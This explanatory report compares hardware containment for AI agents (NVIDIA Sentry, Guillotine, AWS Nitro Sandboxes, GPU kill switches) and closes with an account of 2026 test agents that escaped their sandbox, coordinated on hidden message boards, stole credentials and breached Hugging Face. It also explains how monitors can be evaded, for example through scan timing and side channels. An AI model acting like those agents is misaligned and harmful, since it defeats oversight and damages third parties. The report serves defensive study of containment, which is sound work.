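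| OVS-DOCA | Control software that sets rules in the card's hardware switch | Packets and connections |

Hardware rules are fast but simple. NVIDIA claims the card can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second. A rule that matches addresses, ports and connections also works on encrypted traffic, because it doesn't need the content. It can't distinguish a harmless prompt from a harmful one, so checks on content need more complex software such as Tower. That software can have bugs on a DPU just as it can on the host, and because it reads the agent's messages, the agent can send it hostile input.

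Quarantine combines software and hardware well because software makes the difficult decision of whether to stop the agent, and the hardware then needs only a simple rule to drop the agent's traffic. Separate cores also relieve the host of security work, which NVIDIA claims can increase agent capacity by up to 20 per cent, according to Help Net Security.

### After the agent takes over the host

The main advantage of a separate processor is that the monitor can keep working after the agent has taken over the host. An agent that controls the host's kernel could disable the host's firewall and edit its logs, but this would not change the rules on the DPU, and the agent's traffic would still have to pass through the DPU. According to the summary of NVIDIA's post, Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records on the DPU, which investigators could use even if the agent had wiped the host.

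Some checks become less reliable than others when an agent takes over the host. A rule that drops all traffic to unlisted servers needs no information from the host, so a takeover doesn't weaken it. Tower can still check the content of requests if the agent hasn't encrypted or disguised the data. Argus depends more on the host, because it reads structures in host memory that the agent can now alter. NVIDIA's description of host memory as the "authoritative source of truth" about system activity holds only while the kernel's records are accurate. Argus also looks for signs of tampering, such as hidden processes, so an agent would have to evade those checks too.

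Argus also works only when the DPU card is in DPU mode, in which the card's own cores control its network functions. An operator who uses the card as an ordinary network adapter does not get this separate layer of control.

### What operators can use now

OpenShell is open source, and operators can run Argus without the rest of Sentry. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) gives instructions for installing Argus on BlueField-3, the previous generation of the card. This setup provides detection from a separate processor, but the operator has to supply the response.

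Vault is at an earlier stage. WWT calls it a proof of concept and advises customers to use non-production systems to test its control over which programs can run.

Sentry as a whole requires BlueField-4 and is part of a reference design, a blueprint that manufacturers and cloud providers use to build their own systems. A company can therefore adopt the design before it has a machine that runs Sentry. When NVIDIA introduced the platform in September 2026, Help Net Security quoted Scale AI's chief executive as saying that his company was using the reference design to build agent systems, but he did not mention Sentry.

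In October, NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which splits OpenShell and Sentry between Vera CPUs and BlueField-4 in the same way, and said it was available immediately. Help Net Security reports that manufacturers and cloud providers are still building the necessary infrastructure, and that the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring the architecture. The architecture also supports smaller local machines such as DGX Spark and DGX Station. A local machine without a BlueField-4 card could run OpenShell but would not have Sentry's separate processor.

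## What other kinds of hardware enforcement have been proposed or built?

NVIDIA's Sentry monitors an agent from a card in the same machine, while the agent's code still runs on an ordinary processor. Other designs put enforcement in separate processor cores, in a cloud provider's hypervisor, inside the AI chip, or at the network and power cables. Customers can already rent machines that use the cloud hypervisor, but the other designs have only been proposed or simulated.

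### Guillotine gives the supervisor its own cores

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a 2025 workshop on operating systems. They designed it for very powerful models that might study their sandbox to escape it. On an ordinary processor, a hypervisor and its guests share cores and leave traces in parts such as caches, which hold recently used data. A guest can time its own operations and infer from small delays what the hypervisor has been doing, a leak known as a side channel.

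Guillotine removes these leaks by running the model and the hypervisor on separate cores, called model cores and hypervisor cores. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run its program one instruction at a time, wipe its caches and switch it off. Model cores have no wiring that would let them do any of this to a hypervisor core.

A hypervisor core can also lock the model core's memory settings so that the model cannot create new machine code or alter existing code. This should stop a model from adding code at runtime to make itself more capable. It would also stop a coding agent from compiling a program and running it on the same cores. Scripts could still run if the cores already held an interpreter such as Python's, because an interpreter treats a script as data.

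Separate cores simplify some parts of the processor, because model cores don't need the memory tables or the special execution mode that ordinary hypervisors rely on. The hypervisor software also performs fewer tasks, since it doesn't schedule competing guests. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to verify this software formally, by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. They cite seL4 and mC2, two earlier projects that produced such proofs, and concede that the work is laborious.

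### How the model reaches devices

A model core has no direct connection to a network card, a disk or a GPU, the chip that performs most of a model's calculations. It reaches each device through a port, a permission that the hypervisor grants for that device alone. To send data over the network, the model writes a request into memory that the model cores and hypervisor cores share, then signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the network card itself and puts the result in the shared memory. The hardware also limits how often the model can signal, so a flood of signals can't paralyse the hypervisor.

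Ports are a form of inline enforcement that lets the hypervisor log everything the model sends and receives. The hypervisor can also inspect the model's internal calculations. Mickens and colleagues mention that this access could be used for activation steering, which changes values inside the model during a calculation to make the output less harmful, and for circuit breaking, which halts a calculation that enters a dangerous region of the model. Simpler filters could check only the prompts and replies.

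When a Guillotine hypervisor opens an encrypted connection, it presents a certificate that identifies it as a Guillotine hypervisor, as a warning that the connection may involve a dangerous model. Guillotine hypervisors refuse connections from one another because connected models might help each other become more capable.

### Isolation levels and physical disconnects

Guillotine has six isolation levels:

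1. **Standard:** the model uses its ports under the normal checks.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs.
3. **Severed:** the hypervisor closes every port but leaves the model cores on, so that it can examine them.
4. **Offline:** all cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables.
5. **Decapitation:** the switches damage the cables, and staff have to replace them before a restart.
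6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment that supports them.

The severed level is the most useful for an investigation. Staff can read the model's memory and send the model simulated device replies to see what it does next. Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, so moving straight to the offline level would destroy any evidence there that the hypervisor had not already saved.

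A misbehaviour detector in the hypervisor can raise the isolation level by alerting a control console, a separate machine that operates the disconnect switches. The hypervisor can never lower the level. Seven administrators run the console. At least five must agree to loosen the restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them. If a model persuaded four administrators to help it, those four could not loosen its restrictions, and the other three could still tighten them.

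The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. Guillotine goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks. A model therefore can't free itself by cutting the link to its supervisors, though a faulty cable would also halt harmless work.

Mickens and colleagues propose laws that would require the most dangerous models to run on hypervisors with physical disconnects, with inspectors visiting the sites. The inspectors would check that the disconnects still worked and that nobody had tampered with the hardware. They would also look for added hardware, because a model might persuade a technician to install some.

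Nobody has reported building Guillotine. It would need new processors, and Mickens and colleagues present no prototype or measurements. But some of its parts have precedents. Apple's chips already lock executable memory in a similar way, and existing security hardware can require several people to approve an operation.

### Objections to Guillotine

Edera, which sells hypervisors for AI workloads, criticised the design in *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*. The company has a commercial interest, and the article ends by promoting its products. The objections still deserve an answer, and one starts from a concession in the Guillotine paper.

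Mickens and colleagues write that the best ways to detect misbehaviour are specific to each model and depend on what the model interacts with. Edera argues that this undermines the goal of a general containment system, because every new kind of model might need different monitoring. Mickens and colleagues address this by treating the detector as a replaceable part and designing the rest of the system around it. The ports and disconnects would work the same way for any model. But an automatic stop would be only as general as the detector that ordered it, so Edera's objection is much stronger against automatic stops than against stops ordered by administrators.

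Edera also argues that isolation is a poor fit for modern agents because they are useful only when they control outside systems. An agent with permission to change code on GitHub can do damage without escaping, and a model that writes convincing emails can influence people through a permitted channel. Guillotine partly addresses this because the hypervisor can inspect or restrict each port and the certificate serves as a warning to the other side. But the detector would still have to recognise a harmful email among many useful ones. Closing the ports would remove this problem, but it would also stop the agent from doing any outside work.

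Guillotine could also slow a model down, because all traffic between the model and its devices, including GPUs, passes through the hypervisor cores. Edera warns of a bottleneck there but gives no measurements, and Mickens and colleagues don't estimate the delay, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run, and suggest that the law could compensate companies that use it by reducing their liability.

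Edera considers burning and flooding data centres closer to science fiction than engineering, and questions the assumption that a powerful model would try to escape. Mickens and colleagues admit that their case was speculative in 2025 but argue for preparing early. The sandbox escapes of 2026 make escape attempts less hypothetical, but they don't show that destroying buildings is necessary. The lower isolation levels could be worth having even if nobody built the last two.

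### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Cloud providers sell a milder form of hardware isolation. In November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which it says give each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. Customers can use them for pods, which are small groups of containers that the Kubernetes software manages as units.

The sandboxes build on Nitro, the system beneath the virtual machines that AWS rents out. According to AWS, Nitro has three main components. The Nitro Cards control the machine and handle input and output separately from the main processors. A security chip checks the firmware at start-up and protects it from unauthorised changes. The third component is a deliberately small hypervisor. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, says it only divides the processor and memory among virtual machines (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro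 Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*). Networking and storage software runs on separate computers in the same enclosure.

A customer's instance, called the parent, launches each sandbox and supplies it with processor time and memory. The sandbox runs beside the parent instead of inside it, and the Nitro hypervisor isolates the two from each other. With an ordinary microVM on a Linux host, part of the hypervisor belongs to the host's kernel. An agent that took over the kernel in its Nitro sandbox would still have to get past a hypervisor that the parent's operating system cannot change. However, the parent relays the sandbox's input and output, so any software on the parent that handles this traffic could still be attacked.

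Vaughan-Nichols describes two modes. Isolated mode protects the parent and neighbouring workloads from a compromised sandbox, which is what an operator needs to contain an agent. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the parent's administrators and can use attestation to release secrets only to approved code. Like other trusted execution environments, confidential mode could make an agent harder to monitor.

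Customers turn the feature on with one field in a pod's settings and pay nothing extra for it, but it reduces what a machine can do. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three limits from AWS's documentation:

- A sandbox cannot take direct control of a GPU, so it suits an agent's code and tools better than a large model.
- A machine can run at most five sandboxes for each virtual processor.
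- Sandboxes get half the compute on instances with simultaneous multithreading, in which each core runs two threads at once.

The lost compute probably comes from a precaution against side channels. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that different customers' instances never share a core's threads or its nearest caches. If AWS applied the same rule to sandboxes, it might leave one thread on each core idle. This would address the leak that worries Guillotine's designers without requiring a new processor, but it would also mean that AWS's claim of near-native performance for sandboxes needs qualification.

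Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the sandboxes because Nitro has been in use since 2017. That record is good evidence that Nitro keeps whole instances separate, but the software that launches sandboxes and connects them to their parents is new. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes AWS's work on a formal proof for the hypervisor, the kind of assurance that Mickens and colleagues want for Guillotine. A proof covers only the code and properties in its specification, so it would not show that a customer had given an agent the right permissions.

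AWS's products illustrate this last point. A month before it introduced Nitro Sandboxes, the company released Strands Box, a software sandbox with a separate set of rules for permitted actions. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that isolation does not control how an agent uses a tool inside the sandbox. Like the time-based rule of Lu and colleagues, the rules in Strands Box can depend on earlier actions, for example to limit an agent's payments to $100 a day. Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that these checks add complex code to the trusted computing base, and that bugs in that code could let an agent bypass the rules. An agent with access to valuable accounts would need both virtual machine isolation and rules of this kind, because they address different dangers.

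Other cloud services use similar boundaries. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* introduces Lambda MicroVMs, which use Firecracker to run code from users or AI systems. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft's Azure isolates pods with Kata Containers, open-source software that runs containers inside virtual machines. Google's Agent Sandbox can use either Kata or gVisor, so the strength of its isolation depends on which the operator chooses, as with OpenShell.

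### Off-switches inside accelerators

An accelerator is a chip that speeds up a model's calculations, and GPUs are the most common kind. An off-switch inside one could halt the model even if hostile software controlled the rest of the machine. In a speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, called for real-time kill switches in AI clusters, the large groups of machines that train and run models. He argued that current safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware is secure and people can always pull the plug. Ho also wanted hardware that constantly monitors itself for abnormal behaviour, and secure execution paths in processors and accelerators. His speech didn't specify a circuit for the kill switches or who would control them.

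*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, presents a design in which a trusted monitor outside the GPU determines when to act and sends a 64-byte encrypted message. A small circuit watches data moving from the GPU's caches to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. When the message passes, the circuit checks it against a secret key stored on the chip. A counter makes the circuit reject copies of old messages, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded command. If the message is valid, the circuit disables or slows the GPU's computation, and software can't directly override it.

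Forzani tested the design in RTL, a detailed description of a circuit that engineers can simulate before manufacturing the chip. In tests with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, the switch accepted valid messages, rejected repeated ones and changed state correctly. The cryptographic part would occupy less than one millionth of the GPU's area, or less than 0.0008 square millimetres on a large chip of 800 square millimetres. The extra silicon would therefore cost very little, but a manufacturer would still have to integrate the switch and protect its keys.

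Checking one message takes about 1,376 clock cycles. The time depends on the clock rate, f:

t = 1,376 / f

The check would take about 1.4 microseconds at an assumed clock rate of 1 GHz (one billion cycles per second), or about 0.7 microseconds at 2 GHz.

This authentication time is only part of the containment latency. Before the check starts, the monitor has to detect a forbidden act, determine that the model should be stopped and deliver the message to the chip. After the check, the GPU still has to stop, and so does any script the agent has left running on an ordinary processor. If the monitor took ten seconds to detect an attack, halving the authentication time would make no practical difference.

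Delivery could also fail, because hostile software that recognised a message might discard it before it reached the circuit, leaving the GPU running. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences that a language model has to process before the circuit can receive the hidden bytes. This adds work before authentication, and the message can still be detected, because statistical analysis can pick out the sentences and the decoding leaves a different pattern of activity from normal use. Guillotine's heartbeats avoid the problem of discarded messages because a missing signal triggers the stop, but this means communication faults also cause shutdowns.

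### Comparison of the designs

The designs differ in how much work they interrupt. A sandbox can confine one agent while others keep running, but a GPU switch stops every task on the chip and a power disconnect stops the whole machine.

| Design | What it cuts off | Who or what triggers it | Other work that stops | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Sentry | Requests and network traffic that pass through the DPU | Rules, AI classifiers or an operator | Any work whose traffic the block covers | Part of a reference design that NVIDIA announced in September 2026 |
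| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | Access to the parent instance and neighbouring workloads | No trigger; the boundary is always active | None outside the sandbox | Available to customers since November 2026 |
| Guillotine, severed | All the model's ports | The detector or at least three administrators | Everything that depends on that model | Proposal without a prototype |
| Guillotine, offline | Power and network connections | The detector, at least three administrators, a lost heartbeat or an internal fault | Everything on the machine | Proposal without a prototype |
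| Guillotine, decapitation and immolation | The same connections, through damage to cables or destruction of equipment | The detector or at least three administrators | Everything on the machine until staff replace the cables; after immolation, everything at the site | Proposal without a prototype |
| Forzani's GPU switch | Some or all of the GPU's computation | A trusted external monitor | All work on that GPU | Circuit design tested in simulation |
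| Ho's cluster kill switches | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on how much of the cluster a switch controls | A call for development |

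## What does a claim of containment within milliseconds measure?

Forzani's GPU switch takes about 1.4 microseconds to check a stop message, but a monitor must first detect the agent's forbidden act, decide to stop the agent and send the message. NVIDIA claims that Sentry quarantines an agent within milliseconds, which could be the time for the whole sequence or for only one step.

### The parts of containment latency

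Containment latency is the sum of four times:

containment latency = observation time + decision time + enforcement time + spread time

Observation time runs from the forbidden act until a monitor has data about it. Decision time runs from then until the system orders a stop, and includes any wait for more evidence, a classifier's verdict or a person's approval. Enforcement time is how long the first control takes to act on the order, for example by dropping the agent's packets. Spread time is how long the stop then takes to reach every other copy of the agent and every other connection it can use.

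Suppose the first packet from `sync`, the program that tries to send `report.csv` to an unfamiliar server, breaks a fixed rule on the DPU. The card evaluates the rule in microseconds as the packet passes and blocks all the agent's traffic, perhaps one millisecond after the packet arrived. If the server is instead on the permitted list, only Argus can detect the problem. Argus might take 50 milliseconds to find the process, an outside security platform two seconds to analyse the alert, and the card one millisecond to block the traffic, for a total of just over two seconds. These numbers are invented, but they show how a vendor could truthfully quote one millisecond for enforcement when the whole stop took two thousand times as long.

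Spread time matters when an agent runs in more than one place. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced an integration with Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service that runs an agent's loop on a different server from the sandboxes that execute its work. If an operator quarantined one sandbox, the loop might keep running and send work to another.

When a stop command goes out to many machines at once, the slowest machine determines how long the whole group takes to stop. Suppose each of 100 machines has a 99 per cent chance of stopping within five milliseconds, independently of the others. The chance that they all do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the group would take longer than five milliseconds nearly two times in three.

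A stop at the DPU also leaves some connections open. WWT notes that traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network that some operators use for training, goes through separate network cards rather than BlueField-4. A stolen access key is harder still to contain, because it works from any machine until the service it opens starts rejecting it. Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key works. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, OpenShell integrates with HashiCorp Vault, which can issue such keys and is unrelated to DOCA Vault.

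### What NVIDIA's figure leaves undefined

NVIDIA's September press release says that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". Its October press release repeats the claim in almost the same words. Neither gives a number, so the time could be 2 milliseconds or 900.

The start and end of the measurement are also unclear. The agent's attempt triggers a quarantine, but the clock could start at the attempt, when Sentry detects it, or when Sentry decides to act. "Stops" could mean that the card drops the agent's next packet or that the agent's processes end. Biometric Update says the claim applies to a workload, which might be only one of several containers an agent uses.

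The press releases don't state a percentile or a load either. A 99th percentile of five milliseconds would mean that 99 stops in 100 took no longer than that. A median of five milliseconds would be a much weaker claim, because half the stops could have taken longer, some by seconds. The load would include the number of agents, the amount of traffic and the number of rules the card had to apply. Without it, a buyer can't tell whether the figure describes an idle machine or a busy one.

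The same words could therefore describe several measurements:

| What "within milliseconds" might measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent acts | Sentry has data about the act | Deciding, blocking and reaching other copies |
| Decision | Sentry has the data | Sentry orders a quarantine | Noticing the act, blocking and reaching other copies |
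| Enforcement | Sentry orders a quarantine | The card blocks the agent's traffic | Noticing the act, deciding and reaching other copies |
| All three on one machine | The agent acts | The card blocks the agent's traffic | Other machines, other routes and stolen keys |
| Full containment latency | The agent acts | No copy of the agent can have any further effect | Nothing |

Enforcement is probably the safest reading, since NVIDIA attributes the milliseconds to "in-silicon security enforcement". The combined figure for one machine is also plausible when a packet breaks a simple rule, but less so when Sentry's decision depends on a memory scan and an outside analysis.

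NVIDIA's October press release also contains the slower figure for ServiceNow's integration, which lets a company revoke an agent's access "within seconds". This figure also has no stated start point, end point or percentile. But it covers access across several systems, so it may better indicate how long a company would wait before an agent was harmless everywhere.

Two other speed claims for the platform describe throughput, the amount of data the card can handle each second. One is NVIDIA's figure of 800 gigabits per second, and the other is the phrase "at line speed" in an AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's September technical post. Throughput does not determine delay, since a card could process 800 gigabits every second and still hold each packet for a while before releasing it.

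NVIDIA also reports that security companies have run their agent-safety models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX platform than on existing systems. This could shorten the decision time, but the ratio doesn't give the time itself. A 20-fold speedup would cut a two-second decision to 100 milliseconds, and a 100-millisecond decision to five. "Faster" might also mean that the platform handles more messages per second without answering each one sooner. If a classifier ran on LPX, its verdict would have to reach the agent's machine before the DPU there could act.

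### Scans and short-lived processes

The DPU inspects each packet as it passes, but Argus detects new processes only when it scans the host's memory. Operators can set the delay between scans in milliseconds, seconds or minutes, and the NVIDIA guide to Argus gives no default value. On the same hardware, a delay of ten seconds will give a very different observation time from a delay of ten milliseconds.

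A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that each scan is instantaneous, that scans take place every S milliseconds and that the agent acts at a random moment. If the act causes a lasting change, such as a process that keeps running, the next scan will find it. The wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to S, so:

average wait = S / 2

A process that ends before the next scan leaves nothing for that scan to find in the list of running processes. If the process lives for L milliseconds, and L is shorter than S, a scan sees it only if the process started during the L milliseconds before that scan:

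chance of being seen = L / S

If Argus scanned every 100 milliseconds, it would detect a lasting change after 50 milliseconds on average and 100 at worst. It would have only a 5 per cent chance of detecting a process that ran for five milliseconds. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Argus.

Repetition improves the odds. If the agent starts n such processes at unrelated moments, the chance that a scan sees at least one of them is:

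1 − (1 − L / S)ⁿ

For 20 processes this comes to about 64 per cent. An agent would probably reveal itself if it needed many short commands, but probably not if it needed only one.

Operators can shorten the delay between scans, though each scan uses some of the card's processing time. The setting controls only this gap, so the time each scan takes adds to the delay, and Argus has more to read on a host with more processes. The guide also lists configurable limits on how many processes, threads and open files Argus collects, with a warning when it reaches one. This dependence on load is one reason to report a latency figure with the load under which it was measured.

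The calculation also assumes that the agent can't predict the scans. An agent that knew the schedule could start its process just after one scan and finish before the next, which would reduce the chance of detection to zero. NVIDIA claims that Sentry is invisible to agents. If that is right, an agent would not know the schedule.

Some short acts leave evidence that a later scan can find. Argus can read the command history of Bash, a common Linux shell, and report each command with the time it ran, even if the command finished before the scan. It can't do this for any other shell. The history helps an investigator reconstruct an attack, but by the time Argus reports a command, the command has already had its effect.

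Argus's messages carry timestamps with nanosecond precision, which could give a false impression of speed, because a message can record an act to the nanosecond and still arrive ten seconds late. For a new process, Argus reports the process's start time and the message time, so a tester could subtract the first from the second to estimate the observation time if the host's and card's clocks agreed. This would not work for a network connection, because its creation time field holds the time when Argus first observed the connection.

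The guide specifies only a few intervals, all for GPUs. By default, Argus reports each GPU's activity once a second and its make and model once a minute. These rates suit routine monitoring but are far too slow to support a stop within milliseconds.

### "Up to 1,000 times faster"

NVIDIA's best-known speed claim for Argus is older than Sentry. In 2025, NVIDIA said that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "existing agentless solutions". An "agent" here is a monitoring program installed on the host, not an AI agent, and agentless tools inspect a machine without one.

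The multiple stayed the same in 2026, but the wording of the comparison changed slightly. NVIDIA compared DOCA with "software-only agentless approaches", and GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* refers to existing agentless runtime solutions, a phrase that suggests tools that inspect running systems. NVIDIA's two posts do not name the rival tools, give their detection times or describe a test. The claim also covers only detection, not the time needed to stop anything.

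The multiple fits very different speeds, depending on the rival tool:

| Detection time of the rival tool | Detection time if Argus is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 milliseconds |
| 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |
| 1 day | 86 seconds |

"Up to" weakens the claim further, because it describes the best result and not a typical one.

The comparison also excludes an important alternative, monitors that run inside the host's kernel. Such a monitor attaches a small program to the kernel function that starts processes. The kernel runs this program every time a process starts, so the monitor doesn't have to scan for new ones. The five-millisecond process, which scans would usually miss, would trigger the monitor at once. Lu and colleagues' security framework similarly checks system calls as they happen.

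Neither of NVIDIA's posts gives a latency for in-kernel monitors, so the claim doesn't show which kind of monitor is faster. *Sandlock*'s measurements give a rough idea of how fast software on the host can be. Supervision added only about 35 microseconds to a network round trip, even though the kernel had to pass the call to another program and wait for an answer, which is more work than a check inside the kernel would need. That figure is the delay to a permitted call, not the time to quarantine an agent, but a ten-millisecond quarantine would take almost 300 times as long.

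Independence is therefore a stronger argument for a separate processor than speed. An operator could use both kinds of monitor, the in-kernel one to catch brief acts and the one on the DPU to keep working after a takeover.

### What can happen in ten milliseconds

A latency is short or long only in comparison with the harm it should prevent. At 800 gigabits per second, the top speed that NVIDIA quotes for the card, ten milliseconds is enough to send one gigabyte:

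800 Gb/s × 0.01 s = 8 Gb = 1 GB

Few agents would have a connection that fast to the outside world, but two machines in the same data centre might. The table compares it with a connection of one gigabit per second. Its figures are for a connection that is already open and running at full speed, and they leave out the extra data that network protocols add.

| What the agent sends | At 800 Gb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
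|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte secret key | Less than 1 nanosecond | About 0.3 microseconds |
| A 1 MB spreadsheet | 10 microseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| A 1 GB database | 10 milliseconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 TB of model weights | 10 seconds | About 2.2 hours |

Opening a new connection gives the defender extra time. An ordinary encrypted connection needs about two round trips before the sender can transmit any data. If a round trip to the server takes 20 milliseconds, no part of `report.csv` can leave for about 40 milliseconds, so a quarantine triggered by the first packet and completed in ten milliseconds would keep the whole file from leaving. But an agent with an open connection to a permitted server could send data immediately. A key is also short enough to fit inside a single request to look up a server's name, which doesn't require a connection.

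Language models work far more slowly than networks. *Caging the Agents* gives a range of model reply times that starts at 500 milliseconds, fifty times as long as a ten-millisecond quarantine. The quarantine would be complete before the model could detect a problem and try another route. If an attack needs a dozen decisions from the model, even a stop within a second or two could end it after the first few.

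However, the model can write a script in one step, and the script can then make thousands of requests without waiting for another reply. A defender who compares quarantine time only with the model's response time will underestimate how much an agent can do before quarantine stops it.

Quarantine works best against harms that grow with time, such as copying a large set of files, encrypting a disk, guessing passwords or searching a network for weak machines. For many of these, a stop within milliseconds is only slightly better than one within seconds. An agent stealing a terabyte of model weights at one gigabit per second would have copied 1.25 megabytes after ten milliseconds and 250 megabytes after two seconds, both tiny fractions of the total. The extra speed matters much more when the harm takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. If the agent was copying a one-gigabyte database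 over the 800-gigabit link, a stop after one second would save nothing and a stop after five milliseconds would save half, though that may not help much, since half of a customer database is still a serious leak.

An agent can send a key, make a payment, publish a private document or delete the only copy of a file with a single request. Once the receiving server has accepted that request, a quarantine can prevent the next one but can't undo the first. The operator can prevent this kind of damage only by refusing the request before it takes effect, or by never giving the agent the key or the permission.

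Biometric Update describes an NVIDIA experiment that illustrates this kind of prevention. In ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours, agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub project. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and mistakenly approved one, a malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and the agents never wrote to the project. A quarantine, however fast, would have begun only after the agent had received its new permission or used it. But the test was small and run by the product's maker, and the malformed proposal may have been easier to reject than a well-formed one with the same permission.

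Quarantine can also follow a refusal. NVIDIA says that a file request blocked by DOCA Vault can be a strong sign that an attacker has compromised the workload. In that case the agent has done no harm when its request is refused, and the latency determines how many other routes it can try before it is quarantined. If each attempt took 55 microseconds, like *Sandlock*'s supervised round trip, a script could make about 180 attempts in ten milliseconds and more than 18,000 in a second. A fast quarantine could therefore help considerably against an agent that is searching for a gap in the rules, provided that its first attempts were all refused.

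## Would faster hardware containment have stopped the agent breaches of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months later, when NVIDIA announced its Sentry platform, NVIDIA vice-president Justin Boitano told reporters that Sentry "could have stopped the breach if it was being used in frontier labs" early on. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* quotes him from Reuters. He also repeats NVIDIA's claim of a quarantine within milliseconds in *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

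The first claim could be true even if the milliseconds made no difference, because it covers the whole platform. That includes OpenShell, which NVIDIA had previewed in March, whereas it announced Sentry only after the breach. Whether the claim is true also depends largely on what "early on" means. In Digital Trends' report, the platform would have been running during OpenAI's evaluation, but agents had already probed OpenAI's systems during training runs that spring. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells the hardware and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face.

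### From the first note to the attack

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the breach grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck on these 198 looked for other ways to pass.

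The first sign came on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to Artifactory. On 8 May, another agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and over the following weeks such notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents a shared login that let them write to Artifactory, so they didn't have to break in to leave the notes.

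By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting unauthorized internet access. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), a blog post by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says the team did nothing about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

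On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI intervened only after the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and took the server offline. They removed the shared login, blocked the flaw they knew about and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuild unintentionally erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

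That evening, an agent started a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their investigation, so the account of what staff knew and when comes only from OpenAI.

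On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained secret credentials from a Hugging Face server, and 26 minutes later those credentials were on the message board. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised program to administrator access across several clusters of machines. On 13 July, they copied private source code.

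The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies connected the cases.

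The table lists what a rule could have flagged at each stage. Both the choice of rules and the assessment of whether OpenAI had them in force are judgements made with hindsight.

| Stage | What was visible | Rule that would have flagged it | Was the rule in force? | Time until OpenAI intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notes, from 12 May | Files that agents wrote to Artifactory | Agents may download packages but not write files | No, the shared login allowed writing | 54 days |
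| First internet access, 26 May | Forbidden connections, which an internal team saw | Artifactory may contact only listed package sites | OpenAI banned internet access for these agents, but Artifactory's connection did not enforce the ban | 40 days |
| Network scan, 27 June | An alert, and the message board behind it | A scan of the internal network stops the run | The alert existed, but staff decided whether to stop | 8 days |
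| Crash, 4–5 July | The outage, an alert and an unauthorised user | An unauthorised administrator account takes the server offline | The alert existed, and staff took the server offline | Less than a day |
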